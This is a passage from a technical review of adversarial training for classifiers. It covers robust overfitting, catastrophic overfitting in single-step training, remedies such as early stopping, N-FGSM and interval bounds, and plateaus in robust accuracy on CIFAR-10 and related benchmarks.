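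Comparing whole runs of different lengths can give a much smaller effect. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares CIFAR-10 training runs of 50, 100, 200 and 400 epochs. Going from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy by only 0.64 points. With additional unlabelled images, longer training didn't help either, in runs of up to 800 epochs.

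### Learning rates and early stopping

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. For CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues started the rate at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. Robust test error dropped briefly after the first cut, then rose for most of the rest of training.

Robust overfitting can begin without a sudden cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust error began to rise before any cut, and after only nine epochs in the $\ell_2$ run. One of the ImageNet models barely changed until the learning rate reached 0.001. Perhaps robust overfitting begins once updates are small enough for the network to fit individual training images closely, and the learning rate at which this happens depends on the dataset.

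Training can also end before robust overfitting begins. Rice and colleagues used single-step training with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero over 50 epochs. Their final robust error was 53.2%, about the same as the 53.7% at the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. Robust overfitting returned when they ran the same kind of schedule for too many epochs. Researchers who tune the length of training may therefore never see the problem, as the practice explanation predicts.

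The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust error on held-out images throughout training and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest error. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the checkpoint theyselected had a robust test error of 46.9%. The best checkpoint on the test set itself had 46.7%, so a small held-out set was enough to find a nearly optimal checkpoint.

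Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress in adversarial training. The TRADES paper had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, well below what people expected from plain PGD training. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same network and attack.

Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, and none worked better than early stopping. Making the network wider improved both the best and the final error but left a gap between them. Adding 500,000 images that another classifier had labelled lowered the best error to 40.2%, but the final error still averaged 47.1% because it fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

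### Memorised labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute robust overfitting to the one-hot labels normally used in training, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A probability of 1 may be too high for an attacked image that lies near the boundary between two classes.

As an extreme case, suppose that the largest difference between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog at any pixel is 10 brightness levels. With a radius of 8, an attacker can turn either one into the picture halfway between them. If the network gives that picture a probability $p$ of being a cat and $1-p$ of being a dog, its loss is $-\ln p$ under one label and $-\ln(1-p)$ under the other. At least one of these is 0.69 or more, whatever $p$ is. With a radius of 4, the two pictures have no altered version in common, so this lower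 bound no longer applies.

The networks reached almost 100% robust accuracy on real training images, so those images can't conflict this badly very often. More plausibly, a network can fit one-hot labels on difficult images only by memorising them, which makes its class boundaries worse for new images.

Networks can memorize adversarial training examples. When Dong, Xu and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images, although plain PGD training failed to converge.

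Two findings have been offered as evidence that memorised labels cause robust overfitting. First, robust overfitting didn't occur at small radii, where an attacked image stays close to the original and the one-hot label remains appropriate. Second, difficult images were largely the same for different networks. When the training images were ranked by adversarial loss for two networks with different random seeds, Kendall's rank coefficient was 0.85, meaning that about 92% of image pairs were in the same order. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the images, but this doesn't show that fitting difficult images causes the decline in robustness.

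Their remedy is temporal ensembling. For each training image $i$, the program keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i).$$

It then adds a penalty to the loss when the prediction on the attacked image differs from this average. If the network's confidence on an image has been low, the penalty discourages a sudden jump to high confidence. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

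| Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.7 | 41.8 | 5.9 |
| PGD, label smoothing | 49.0 | 44.4 | 4.6 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.2 | 49.7 | 0.5 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 50.4 | 49.8 | 0.6 |
| Co-teaching | 49.6 | 48.5 | 1.1 |
| PGD, temporal ensembling | 50.6 | 49.6 | 1.0 |

Dong, Xu and colleagues say that their method gives better robustness than the others. Its best checkpoints were the most robust here, but self-adaptive training and the combination of distillation and weight averaging were slightly more robust at the end of training. Several different methods nearly eliminated the decline, so the success of any one of them is weak evidence about what causes it.

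### Small-loss examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the harm comes from attacked images with a *small* loss. As a network becomes more robust, an attack of fixed strength becomes too weak to raise the loss much on some images, and they argue that further training on those images harms the network.

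One study adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and left out images according to their loss. Leaving out small-loss images prevented robust overfitting, but leaving out large-loss images did not. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped.

The comparison isn't quite even, because small-loss images were removed from the beginning of training but large-loss images only shortly before robust overfitting would start. Ignoring an image once its loss is small also works like early stopping for that image, so it might prevent robust overfitting even if the real cause were memorised labels.

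Some of the disagreement may be about timing. If an image is difficult at epoch 90 but has a small loss at epoch 120, the network may have just memorised its label. But timing can't explain why robust overfitting persisted when Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images beforehand.

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) adds to the conflicting evidence by reporting almost no robust overfitting when training used only the higher-quality half of the images. Removing images at random usually left the overfitting in place. The choice of images therefore matters a great deal, and a smaller training set isn't harmful in itself.

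Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps all the images but sets a minimum loss. When an image's loss falls below that minimum, the program either rescales the loss or slightly changes the weights to raise it. They report that this eliminates robust overfitting and improves robustness.

### A distribution that changes during training

Each update in adversarial training changes the attack, and therefore the images the network trains on next, whereas the data in ordinary training stay the same. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) propose that these images become harder to generalise from.

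Researchers saved a network at several points during adversarial training and used each saved version to generate adversarial copies of all the training and test images. For each version, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images, without attacking them further, and tested it on the altered test images.

On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.9% at the 120th. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%. These increases coincided with the start of robust overfitting. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced both the robust overfitting and the new networks' errors.

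Tian and Mao connect the difficulty to what they call local dispersion. As training continued, the attack's changes became smaller but pointed in more varied directions. They also prove an upper bound on generalisation error that is lower when the changes are less dispersed.

The altered training and test images may not come from the same distribution, because the saved network had learned from the training images but not the test images. Once that network overfits, the attack may change the two sets in different ways, and a new network trained on one would then do badly on the other. The higher error could therefore be a consequence of robust overfitting rather than its cause.

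Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, attribute the loss of robustness to the attack getting worse during training rather than to the network overfitting. They found that FGSM perturbations deteriorated into random noise after long training, and that a better attack mostly prevented the loss. This may well explain some failures of single-step training, but it doesn't easily explain the results of Rice and colleagues, who saw robustness fall under the same ten-step PGD attack they used in training.

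Researchers still disagree about the cause. In 2025, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposed another explanation, based on the features a network learns for different classes.

### Which causes need images?

None of these explanations requires the inputs to be photographs, although nearly all the evidence comes from photographs.

Memorising labels can cause robust overfitting wherever an attacker can bring an input close to another class. In segmentation, every pixel has a one-hot label, and this is likely to happen at the edges of objects. In detection, the explanation applies to the class loss but not directly to the box coordinates, which have no one-hot labels. A malicious program stays malicious after any permitted change, so its label remains correct. But its features may come to match those of a harmless program, and the malware detector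 would then have to fit opposite labels to matching features.

The small-loss explanation applies whenever the training attack becomes too weak for some examples. This seems to happen with malware, where attacks succeed quickly at first but later usually reach their iteration limit.

The distribution of adversarial examples can shift during training whenever the attack depends on the model's current weights, so this could affect detection, segmentation, speech and malware. The spread of the attack's changes is harder to measure for programs, because replacing an instruction has no direction, unlike brightening a pixel.

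The radius affected robust overfitting in all the image experiments that varied it, which supports the perturbation explanation. But a large radius doesn't always cause it, at least on a dataset as easy as MNIST. Tian and Mao trained on MNIST with the same objective and a radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 76/255, much larger than usual) and saw no robust overfitting.

### Longer training in segmentation

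The segmentation models of Croce and colleagues include three pairs that differ only in training length, all trained with five attack steps. The table shows how the longer run changed each score, in percentage points. The VOC models started from ordinary weights and the ADE20K models from robust ones.

| Score | UPerNet, VOC, 50 → 300 epochs | UPerNet, ADE20K, 32 → 128 | Segmenter, ADE20K, 32 → 128 |
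|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pixel accuracy | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Clean mIoU | +2.4 | +6.5 | +2.7 |
| Pixel accuracy, 4/255 | +1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| mIoU, 4/255 | +5.8 | +3.5 | +0.7 |
| Pixel accuracy, 8/255 | +6.2 | −4.2 | −0.9 |
| mIoU, 8/255 | +6.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Robust pixel accuracy at 8/255 rose from 65.3% to 71.5% on VOC but fell from 30.6% to 26.4% for UPerNet on ADE20K. The experiment can't show either that robust overfitting occurs on ADE20K or that it doesn't occur on VOC.

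These scores come only from the end of each run. The 300-epoch VOC model might have scored higher at epoch 200 and then declined. It also started from ordinary weights, so it had a lot of robustness to learn, which could hide some overfitting. There are no scores on attacked training images either, so we can't tell whether the ADE20K model was fitting them better while it got worse on test images.

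Croce and colleagues trained all these models at 4/255, so the largest fall is at twice the training radius. At 4/255, UPerNet on ADE20K lost only 0.7 points of pixel accuracy and gained 3.5 points of mIoU. The longer run may have improved recognition of rare classes and worsened recognition of common ones. That would raise mIoU and lower pixel accuracy without any robust overfitting.

The learning rates also differ at the same epoch, because each run's rate rose briefly and then fell gradually towards zero over the full length of the run. At epoch 32, the shorter UPerNet run on ADE20K had almost finished reducing its rate, while the longer run's rate was still roughly three quarters of its peak or higher. Even in image classification, a schedule that ends at the right time can avoid robust overfitting, so it may not appear in either run.

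### Detection, speech and malware

The detection result at the start, a small gain on clean images and a small drop under all three attacks, is what robust overfitting would produce. But Li and colleagues compared two complete runs, so, as with segmentation, the result doesn't show whether robustness peaked earlier or whether the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

Two of the speech studies were also poorly suited to detecting robust overfitting, so neither is evidence that speech recognisers avoid it. Kürzinger and colleagues trained on adversarial examples only in the last five of ten epochs, and Sun and colleagues never attacked the finished network.

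For malware, Lucas and colleagues did test the same detectors at several points in training. The table shows averages over detectors trained with different numbers of attack passes, except for appended bytes, which had only one detector. "Attack success" refers to the attack used in training, and the detection rate is for unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training attack | Attack success (%), 10,000 → 55,000 batches | Detection rate (%), 10,000 → 25,000 → 55,000 |
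|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 21 → 14 | 89.8 → 93.7 → 94.8 |
| In-place replacement | 15 → 10 | 92.4 → 94.4 → 95.4 |
| Appended bytes | 30 after 55,000 | 84.4 → 87.0 → 90.1 |

Detection of unaltered malware improved throughout training, as did robustness to displacement and in-place replacement, which is the opposite of robust overfitting. Training on appended bytes produced most of its gain in robustness within the first 10,000 batches. But the full 55,000 batches made up only one epoch. Each batch contained four altered programs drawn from about 101,000 eligible ones, so each eligible program was used in altered form about twice on average. Robust overfitting started early in the $\ell_2$ run on SVHN, but even there it took nine epochs to appear. Lucas and colleagues stopped because training took so long and the gains were shrinking, so their result is weak evidence of what would happen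 after ten or twenty epochs.

### The test that is missing

A proper test for robust overfitting would follow a single run well past the point where robustness stops improving. At every checkpoint, it would measure the average loss under attack on the same training examples and the same held-out examples. The attack should use the training radius and the same settings throughout, but it must compute new perturbations against each checkpoint. The run should also include many epochs at a low learning rate, so that it doesn't end just as overfitting begins.

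In segmentation, the attack would need to use much less compute than SEA. SEA takes 900 passes per image, so attacking all 1,449 VOC validation images after each of 50 epochs would take about 65 million passes. The training itself, with five attack steps on 8,498 images, takes only 2.5 million. Running one 300-iteration attack on 100 training and 100 validation images after each epoch would reduce the test to 3 million passes. The full SEA would be necessary only for the best and final checkpoints.

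Malware would take longer. Lucas and colleagues needed one to ten days per epoch, so ten epochs could take more than three months, not counting any additional testing.

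## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure of single-step training that can destroy a model's robustness to PGD in about one epoch, whereas robust overfitting takes many epochs to develop.

### How one step can miss

Suppose an attacker can shift an input by a distance $d$ from 0 to 8 in one direction, and the loss at that distance is

$$L(d)=\frac{d\,(8-d)}{16}.$$

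The slope at $d=0$ is 1/2, so FGSM moves the full distance to $d=8$, where the loss is 0, the same as at the start. This step passes the maximum loss of 1 at $d=4$. Two steps of size 4 would end at the maximum, because the first reaches it and the slope there is zero, so the second doesn't move.

A network whose loss rises in a straight line, $d/8$, also has a worst-case loss of 1, so it is just as vulnerable as the network with the curved loss. But single-step training measures a loss of 1 for the first network and 0 for the second. A weight update can therefore lower the measured loss by bending the loss curve, without making the network any safer. The attack then stops producing examples that would correct the fault, so robustness rarely returns by itself.

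### The collapse on CIFAR-10

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 13 of 200, its accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose sharply on both training and test images.

They then retrained the network from epoch 12, taking measurements during training. It stayed robust for about 140 batches, then lost all its robustness over the next 250, a little more than one epoch. During those 250 batches, FGSM changes of every length became about equally harmless. Short changes became the most damaging only later, with the lowest accuracy at about 20% of the full step. In the one-dimensional example, a 20% step goes to $d=1.6$, where the loss is 0.64, compared with 0 for the full step. The example therefore describes the network well after the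 collapse, but less well as the collapse begins, when the FGSM direction seems to have been useless at any distance.

The failure isn't specific to FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the class boundary and moves just past it. Robustness started to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. Longer steps still did more damage than shorter ones, but the steps DeepFool took shrank until they no longer fooled the network. Single-step training can apparently fail because the steps are too short as well as because they overshoot.

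A larger radius makes collapse more likely. In the same study, FGSM training failed at radii above 5/255. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found that a network trained with FGSM on ImageNet kept 25.9% accuracy under a 50-step attack at 4/255, but only 0.08% at 6/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 48.5% at both radii, so it did not reveal the collapse.

Using more attack steps helps prevent collapse, up to a point. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) compared one, two, four and eight steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The single-step CIFAR-10 run collapsed at epoch 19, and none of the multi-step runs did. However, De Jorge and colleagues saw two-step PGD training collapse at larger radii. This isn't surprising, since two steps of 4 could miss the peaks of a loss that rises and falls twice between 0 and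 8, just as one step of 8 misses the peak of $L$.

These comparisons improve only the search for perturbations and keep the min-max objective and the perturbation set the same. Since the better search prevents the collapse, the objective alone can't cause it. This fits the practice explanation best, although the radius clearly affects how good the search has to be.

### Adding patterns to the pictures

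Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested whether the data matter too. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own pattern of broad light and dark areas, $v(y)$, and added it to every picture of that class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

Every entry of $v(y)$ is +1 or −1, so a strength $\beta$ of 6/255 raises or lowers each colour value by 6 levels. They then trained with FGSM at several radii $\epsilon$.

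If $\beta$ was much smaller than $\epsilon$, the patterns made little difference, because an attacker can erase such weak patterns and they are no use for robust classification. If $\beta$ was much larger, the network could classify robustly from the patterns alone. But when the two were about equal, the network overfitted catastrophically, even at 4/255 and 6/255, where FGSM training on the original pictures did not cause this. The group found the same effect on four other image datasets, with a larger network and with $\ell_2$ limits.

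At this middle strength, a robust network needs both the pattern and the picture. The group tested the network on pictures with no patterns and on pictures with another class's pattern to see which it used. Before the collapse, the FGSM-trained network used both, as a PGD-trained network did throughout. After the collapse, the FGSM-trained network used only the patterns, like a network with ordinary training.

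The group also measured how sharply the loss curved around training images. Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept climbing under FGSM, ending about 100 times as high. They argue that combining the two kinds of feature requires a more curved function, and that the extra curvature happens to make FGSM ineffective, which lets the network go back to relying on the easy features.

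A control experiment supports this account. The group removed from each picture whatever overlapped mathematically with the patterns, then added the patterns as before. The network no longer had to combine the picture with the patterns, its curvature stayed low, and none of the previously tested combinations of $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ caused a collapse. An easy feature alone is therefore not enough to cause a collapse.

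The group also made a simpler change, removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 with a low-pass filter. The results are the best evidence that artificial patterns are a reasonable guide to natural pictures. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, then under PGD.

| Radius and pictures | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255, original | 85.6 / 0.0 | 80.9 / 50.6 |
| 8/255, filtered | 81.1 / 47.0 | 80.3 / 49.7 |
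| 16/255, original | 76.3 / 0.0 | 68.0 / 29.2 |
| 16/255, filtered | 78.6 / 0.0 | 66.9 / 28.4 |

Filtering prevented the collapse at 8/255 and barely affected PGD training, but it did not help FGSM at 16/255. So fine detail contributes to the collapse at the smaller radius but can't be the whole cause. The collapsed network at 8/255 also had the best clean accuracy in the table, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would have selected the worst model.

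None of the three explanations predicted that the data would matter this much. The pattern experiment moved the radius at which training fails without changing the objective, the attack or the network. A threshold measured on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to the threshold for street scenes or sound features, even when the attack uses the same norm and radius.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network respond in a fixed way. The paper proposes repairing affected networks by fine-tuning them or resetting some of their weights. According to its abstract, a systematic explanation is still missing.

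### Noise and straighter losses

Adding noise is the remedy that needs the least computation. Wong and colleagues started each FGSM step from a random point inside the allowed ball and clipped the result back into the ball. With this change, catastrophic overfitting appears only at larger radii. De Jorge and colleagues later proposed N-FGSM, which by default adds noise of up to twice the radius, takes a full FGSM step from there, and doesn't clip the total change back to the ball. With a radius of 8, noise might move a colour value from 100 to 110, and the attack would then move it to 118 or 102. The total change can reach 24 levels, three times the attacker's limit at test time.

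In the one-dimensional example, the peak stays hidden because every training example lands at exactly 8. Noise scatters the landing points, so a dip at one distance no longer hides the peak. Consistent with this, De Jorge and colleagues found a smoother loss surface after N-FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had suggested that random starts work by making the changes shorter on average, but N-FGSM's changes are longer, so shorter changes can't be the full explanation.

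The amount of noise has to match the step size. With noise of one radius and a step of 1.25 radii, a CIFAR-10 classifier had 49.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Lengthening the step to 1.5 radii with the same noise reduced robust accuracy to zero. Some settings with a larger network or a larger radius needed three or four radii of noise, or a shorter step. N-FGSM prevents only the sudden collapse, and de Jorge and colleagues still saw robust overfitting on a long schedule.

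GradAlign, the remedy Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, penalises the network when the gradients at the original image and at a random point nearby have different directions. In the example, the slope is +1/2 at $d=0$ and −1/4 at $d=6$, so the penalty would be high. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as much computation as plain FGSM, because it requires differentiating a gradient. It also needs retuning for each radius, and De Jorge and colleagues couldn't find settings that worked for a large network on SVHN at 6/255 or above.

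Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, focuses on "abnormal adversarial examples", inputs that the attack step makes easier to classify instead of harder. The two-pixel picture from the beginning is one, since FGSM lowered its loss by 8. In Lin's experiments at 16/255, the appearance of these examples was closely tied to the onset of collapse, and training on them distorted the class boundary further and produced more of them. Lin's method adds a penalty to discourage them. This addresses the problem more directly than noise does, but it only catches examples where the single step lowers the loss. If the loss peaks partway through the step and ends slightly above its starting value, the example counts as normal, even if the peak is much higher.

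### Replacing the search with a bound

Certified training avoids that problem by calculating an upper limit on the worst-case loss. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the range of values each number in the network can take. If $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2a-b$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for the output and therefore a limit on the loss. The ranges are usually wider than they need to be, and the excess grows with each layer.

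De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, combined this limit with the loss from a single-step attack. One of their versions is a weighted average,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

In the one-dimensional example, the attack loss is 0, but the IBP limit is at least 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the training loss is therefore at least 0.1, so the input doesn't count as safe. The group also tried a less computationally demanding penalty, ForwAbs, which estimates the width of the ranges from the sizes of the weights and needs only one extra forward pass.

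The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network trained for 160 epochs. ForwAbs uses N-FGSM as its attack, and the IBP row uses the calculated bound with no attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| ForwAbs | 37.9 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| IBP | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
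| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |

N-FGSM worked well at 8/255, gave unreliable results at 16/255 and failed at 24/255. The two certified methods avoided the collapse, and IBP did better than ten-step PGD at 24/255 on CIFAR-10. However, a classifier that avoids the collapse at this radius is still correct only one time in six under attack, compared with one in ten for random guessing.

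The benefits also depend on the dataset and the network. Both PGD versions did better on CIFAR-100, and tuning for robustness at large radii lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On SVHN at 12/255, the weighted average caused a collapse that did not occur with N-FGSM alone. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the weighted average's sensitivity in deeper networks, where the calculated limits are extremely loose before training. Segmentation and detection networks are also deep, so these methods may be hard to transfer to them.

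### Changing a few pixels

All the collapses so far involved small changes to every pixel. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) considers an attacker with an $\ell_0$ limit, who can change only a few pixels but by a large amount. Training with one step of an attack designed for this limit also led to catastrophic overfitting.

After an FGSM collapse, applying only part of the attack's perturbation does more damage than applying all of it. The mechanism appears to be different in the sparse case. There, points between the original and the altered image did not fool the network, and the single-step attack chose quite different pixels from those a much stronger attack chose. The paper concludes that the single-step attack mainly picks the wrong pixels, rather than just changing the right ones too much.

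A strict version of the perturbation explanation, in which collapse needs a continuous $\ell_\infty$ ball, is therefore wrong. In all these cases, the training attack is weak enough for the network to learn the attack's particular blind spot. The shape of the perturbation set determines that blind spot and therefore which remedy might help. For example, making the loss more linear along the FGSM direction may help little when the attack perturbs the wrong pixels.

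### Did the two-step segmentation models collapse?

Croce and colleagues saw a similar-looking failure in their segmentation models. Two-step training at 4/255 for 50 epochs, starting from ordinary weights, left a VOC model with almost no robustness. Slow learning is a more natural explanation than catastrophic overfitting, because the same training succeeded when it ran for 300 epochs, and collapsed networks rarely recover with more training.

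The results with different starting weights support the same conclusion. With a robust backbone, 50 epochs of the same two-step training were enough. That model started with some robustness, and training with the weak attack didn't destroy it. The radius was also half the one at which FGSM training usually collapses on CIFAR-10, and the attack took two steps instead of one. The pattern experiment, however, is a reason not to rely much on thresholds from CIFAR-10.

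A similar two-step model on ADE20K, trained from ordinary weights for 128 epochs, fell from 73.4% pixel accuracy to 27.5% at a perturbation radius of 0.5/255 and to 0.8% at 1/255. A VOC model with ordinary training fell from 93.4% to 31.1% and 4.9% at the same radii. The datasets differ, but adversarial training seems to have given the ADE20K model almost no robustness. The model may never have become robust, or it may have become robust and then collapsed, because the class boundary moves very close to the original images after a collapse.

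Learning curves would settle the question. They would show accuracy on the same images after each epoch, under both the two-step training attack and a much longer attack.

| What happened | Accuracy under the two-step attack | Accuracy under a 300-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic overfitting | Rises, then jumps | Rises, then drops to almost zero within a few epochs |
| Slow learning | Stays low for many epochs, then rises | Stays low for many epochs, then rises |
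| Training attack too weak from the start | Rises early | Stays near zero |

In the third case, a segmentation network might learn to withstand two steps of a cross-entropy attack without ever becoming robust, because much of the attack goes into raising the loss on pixels that are already misclassified. The 300-epoch result makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the network could have started that way and improved later.

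Even without the full curves, testing the finished 50-epoch model could partly answer the question. If the model does well under the two-step attack used in its training but fails under the long attack, slow learning can't be the explanation. If it fails under both, it hasn't collapsed.

### FreeAT detectors and single-step speech training

Object detection provides a clearer example of training without catastrophic overfitting. FreeAT moves the perturbation by the full radius after each gradient, much as FGSM does, and de Jorge and colleagues saw FreeAT classifiers collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Li and colleagues' FreeAT detector did not collapse, and it withstood 20-step attacks almost as well as a detector trained with ten-step PGD.

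A model can pass a PGD test and still have collapsed. After some of the collapses that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, PGD couldn't find adversarial examples, and only AutoAttack exposed the failure. The curvature that had disabled FGSM was apparently high enough to disable PGD too. Li and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but their single-step detector came within a point of the PGD-trained one on all three attacks, so a hidden collapse seems unlikely.

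It is less clear why the detector did not collapse. Its training started from a robust backbone, updated that backbone slowly and made only six passes through the data. Any of these might have helped, and the classifiers that collapsed had no robust pre-training. Training a detector with FreeAT from ordinary weights, then testing it at several radii with a stronger attack, would show whether detection itself makes collapse less likely.

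The speech studies can't show whether a recogniser keeps its robustness, because neither used a multi-step attack. Sun and colleagues didn't attack the finished network, and Kürzinger and colleagues used a one-step attack, which a network withstands even after catastrophic overfitting.

The results of Kürzinger and colleagues don't look like a collapse, though. A collapsed image classifier does very well against the attack it was trained on, but their recognisers still got more than half the words wrong under such an attack. They were also trained on few adversarial examples, so they may have had little opportunity to learn to exploit the attack's weakness. More likely, they never became very robust.

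An evaluator can test a speech model for an FGSM-type collapse with very little computation by applying 20%, 60% and 100% of the single-step perturbation and comparing the word error rates. If the 20% perturbation produces the highest error rate, the network has probably collapsed. If the result looks normal, a multi-step attack is still necessary, because this check would miss the kind of failure that happened with DeepFool and with sparse perturbations.

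### What is one step for a program?

Binary features in a malware detector have no intermediate values, since a program either contains an API call or doesn't. The peak at $d=4$ would correspond to half an API call, which is impossible. The closest equivalent of FGSM computes the gradient once and switches on every absent feature with a positive slope.

A single-step attack can still miss the worst case. Suppose a program has the vector [1,0,0] and the detector's loss is 0.1. Adding either missing feature raises the loss, to 0.8 for [1,1,0] and 0.7 for [1,0,1], but adding both lowers it to 0.05. If the loss gradient at [1,0,0] is positive for both missing features, the single step adds both and produces [1,1,1], which has the lowest loss of the four vectors. A detector trained this way could become vulnerable to the single additions that its training attack skips. As with sparse changes to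 images, the attack would fail because it selects the wrong features, not because it moves too far.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues report a similar result. Their detector, trained against an attack that changes one bit at a time, resisted that attack but missed nearly all malware under another attack that was allowed the same changes. However, the training attack ran for 50 steps rather than one. In catastrophic overfitting, robustness also appears and then vanishes during training, but they report only the finished detector, which may never have been robust.

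Lucas and colleagues' training on longer stretches of appended bytes failed in a different way from catastrophic overfitting. Their detector became bad at recognising unaltered malware as well, whereas performance on unaltered inputs usually stays the same or improves after catastrophic overfitting.

The PDF malware detector of Chen, Wang and colleagues should be immune to catastrophic overfitting because it trains on a calculated upper bound on the worst-case loss and uses no attack whose weaknesses it could learn. Such bounds may suit malware better than photographs, since the permitted changes to a file can be few enough to keep them tight.

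## Plateaus in robust performance

A classifier can avoid both kinds of overfitting and still fail on many attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, the most robust classifiers get about 94% of unaltered pictures right, but only about 74% of those attacked at 8/255. Robust accuracy may plateau as networks grow because the training set is too small for them, or as data are added because the network is too small or the data are poor. The best published score may also stop rising because nobody has found, or submitted, a better method.

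### Records for image classifiers

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. In April 2026, its highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images. The highest for CIFAR-100 was 42.66%, from a 2023 network trained with 50 million synthetic images.

A method called MeanSparse seemed to beat both records, scoring 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. It adds a step to a trained network to suppress small variations in the network's internal features. An attack designed to get useful gradients through this step lowered the scores to 73.10% and 42.25%, slightly below the existing records.

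*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 62.12% as the top score on ImageNet at 4/255. That score also comes from a MeanSparse model tested only with AutoAttack, so it may be too high.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, according to Bunzel. That could mean that methods have stopped improving or that few people are updating the list. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dated the last change to RobustBench's code to March 2025.

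### A fitted law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training pictures $D$:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and $E$ is a floor that neither can lower. Suppose the two terms are each 0.10 and the floor is 0.50, for a total loss of 0.70. Growing either the network or the dataset without limit, while holding the other fixed, would lower the loss only to 0.60. A researcher who varied only one of them would see a plateau there and might mistake it for the floor.

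The quality of the synthetic pictures also matters. The group measured it with FID, a score for how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, where 0 is perfect. Their formula sets the floor for imperfect data at $E(1+\mathrm{FID})^{q}$, where $q$ is another fitted number. The fitted floor was 0.48 for perfect data and 0.56 at an FID of 1.76. Those values give a $q$ of about 0.15, which would put the floor at about 0.73 for one of their poorer generators, with an FID of 14.26. Adding pictures from a poor generator may therefore stop helping long before adding pictures from a good one would.

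With perfect data, ten times as much compute is best used to train a network about 3.0 times as large on a dataset about 3.3 times as large. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for their data. One previous record holder had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. Using the same amount of compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.59%.

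The fitted law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the study's best network used. For anyone with a realistic budget, slow improvement is a more immediate problem than the plateau.

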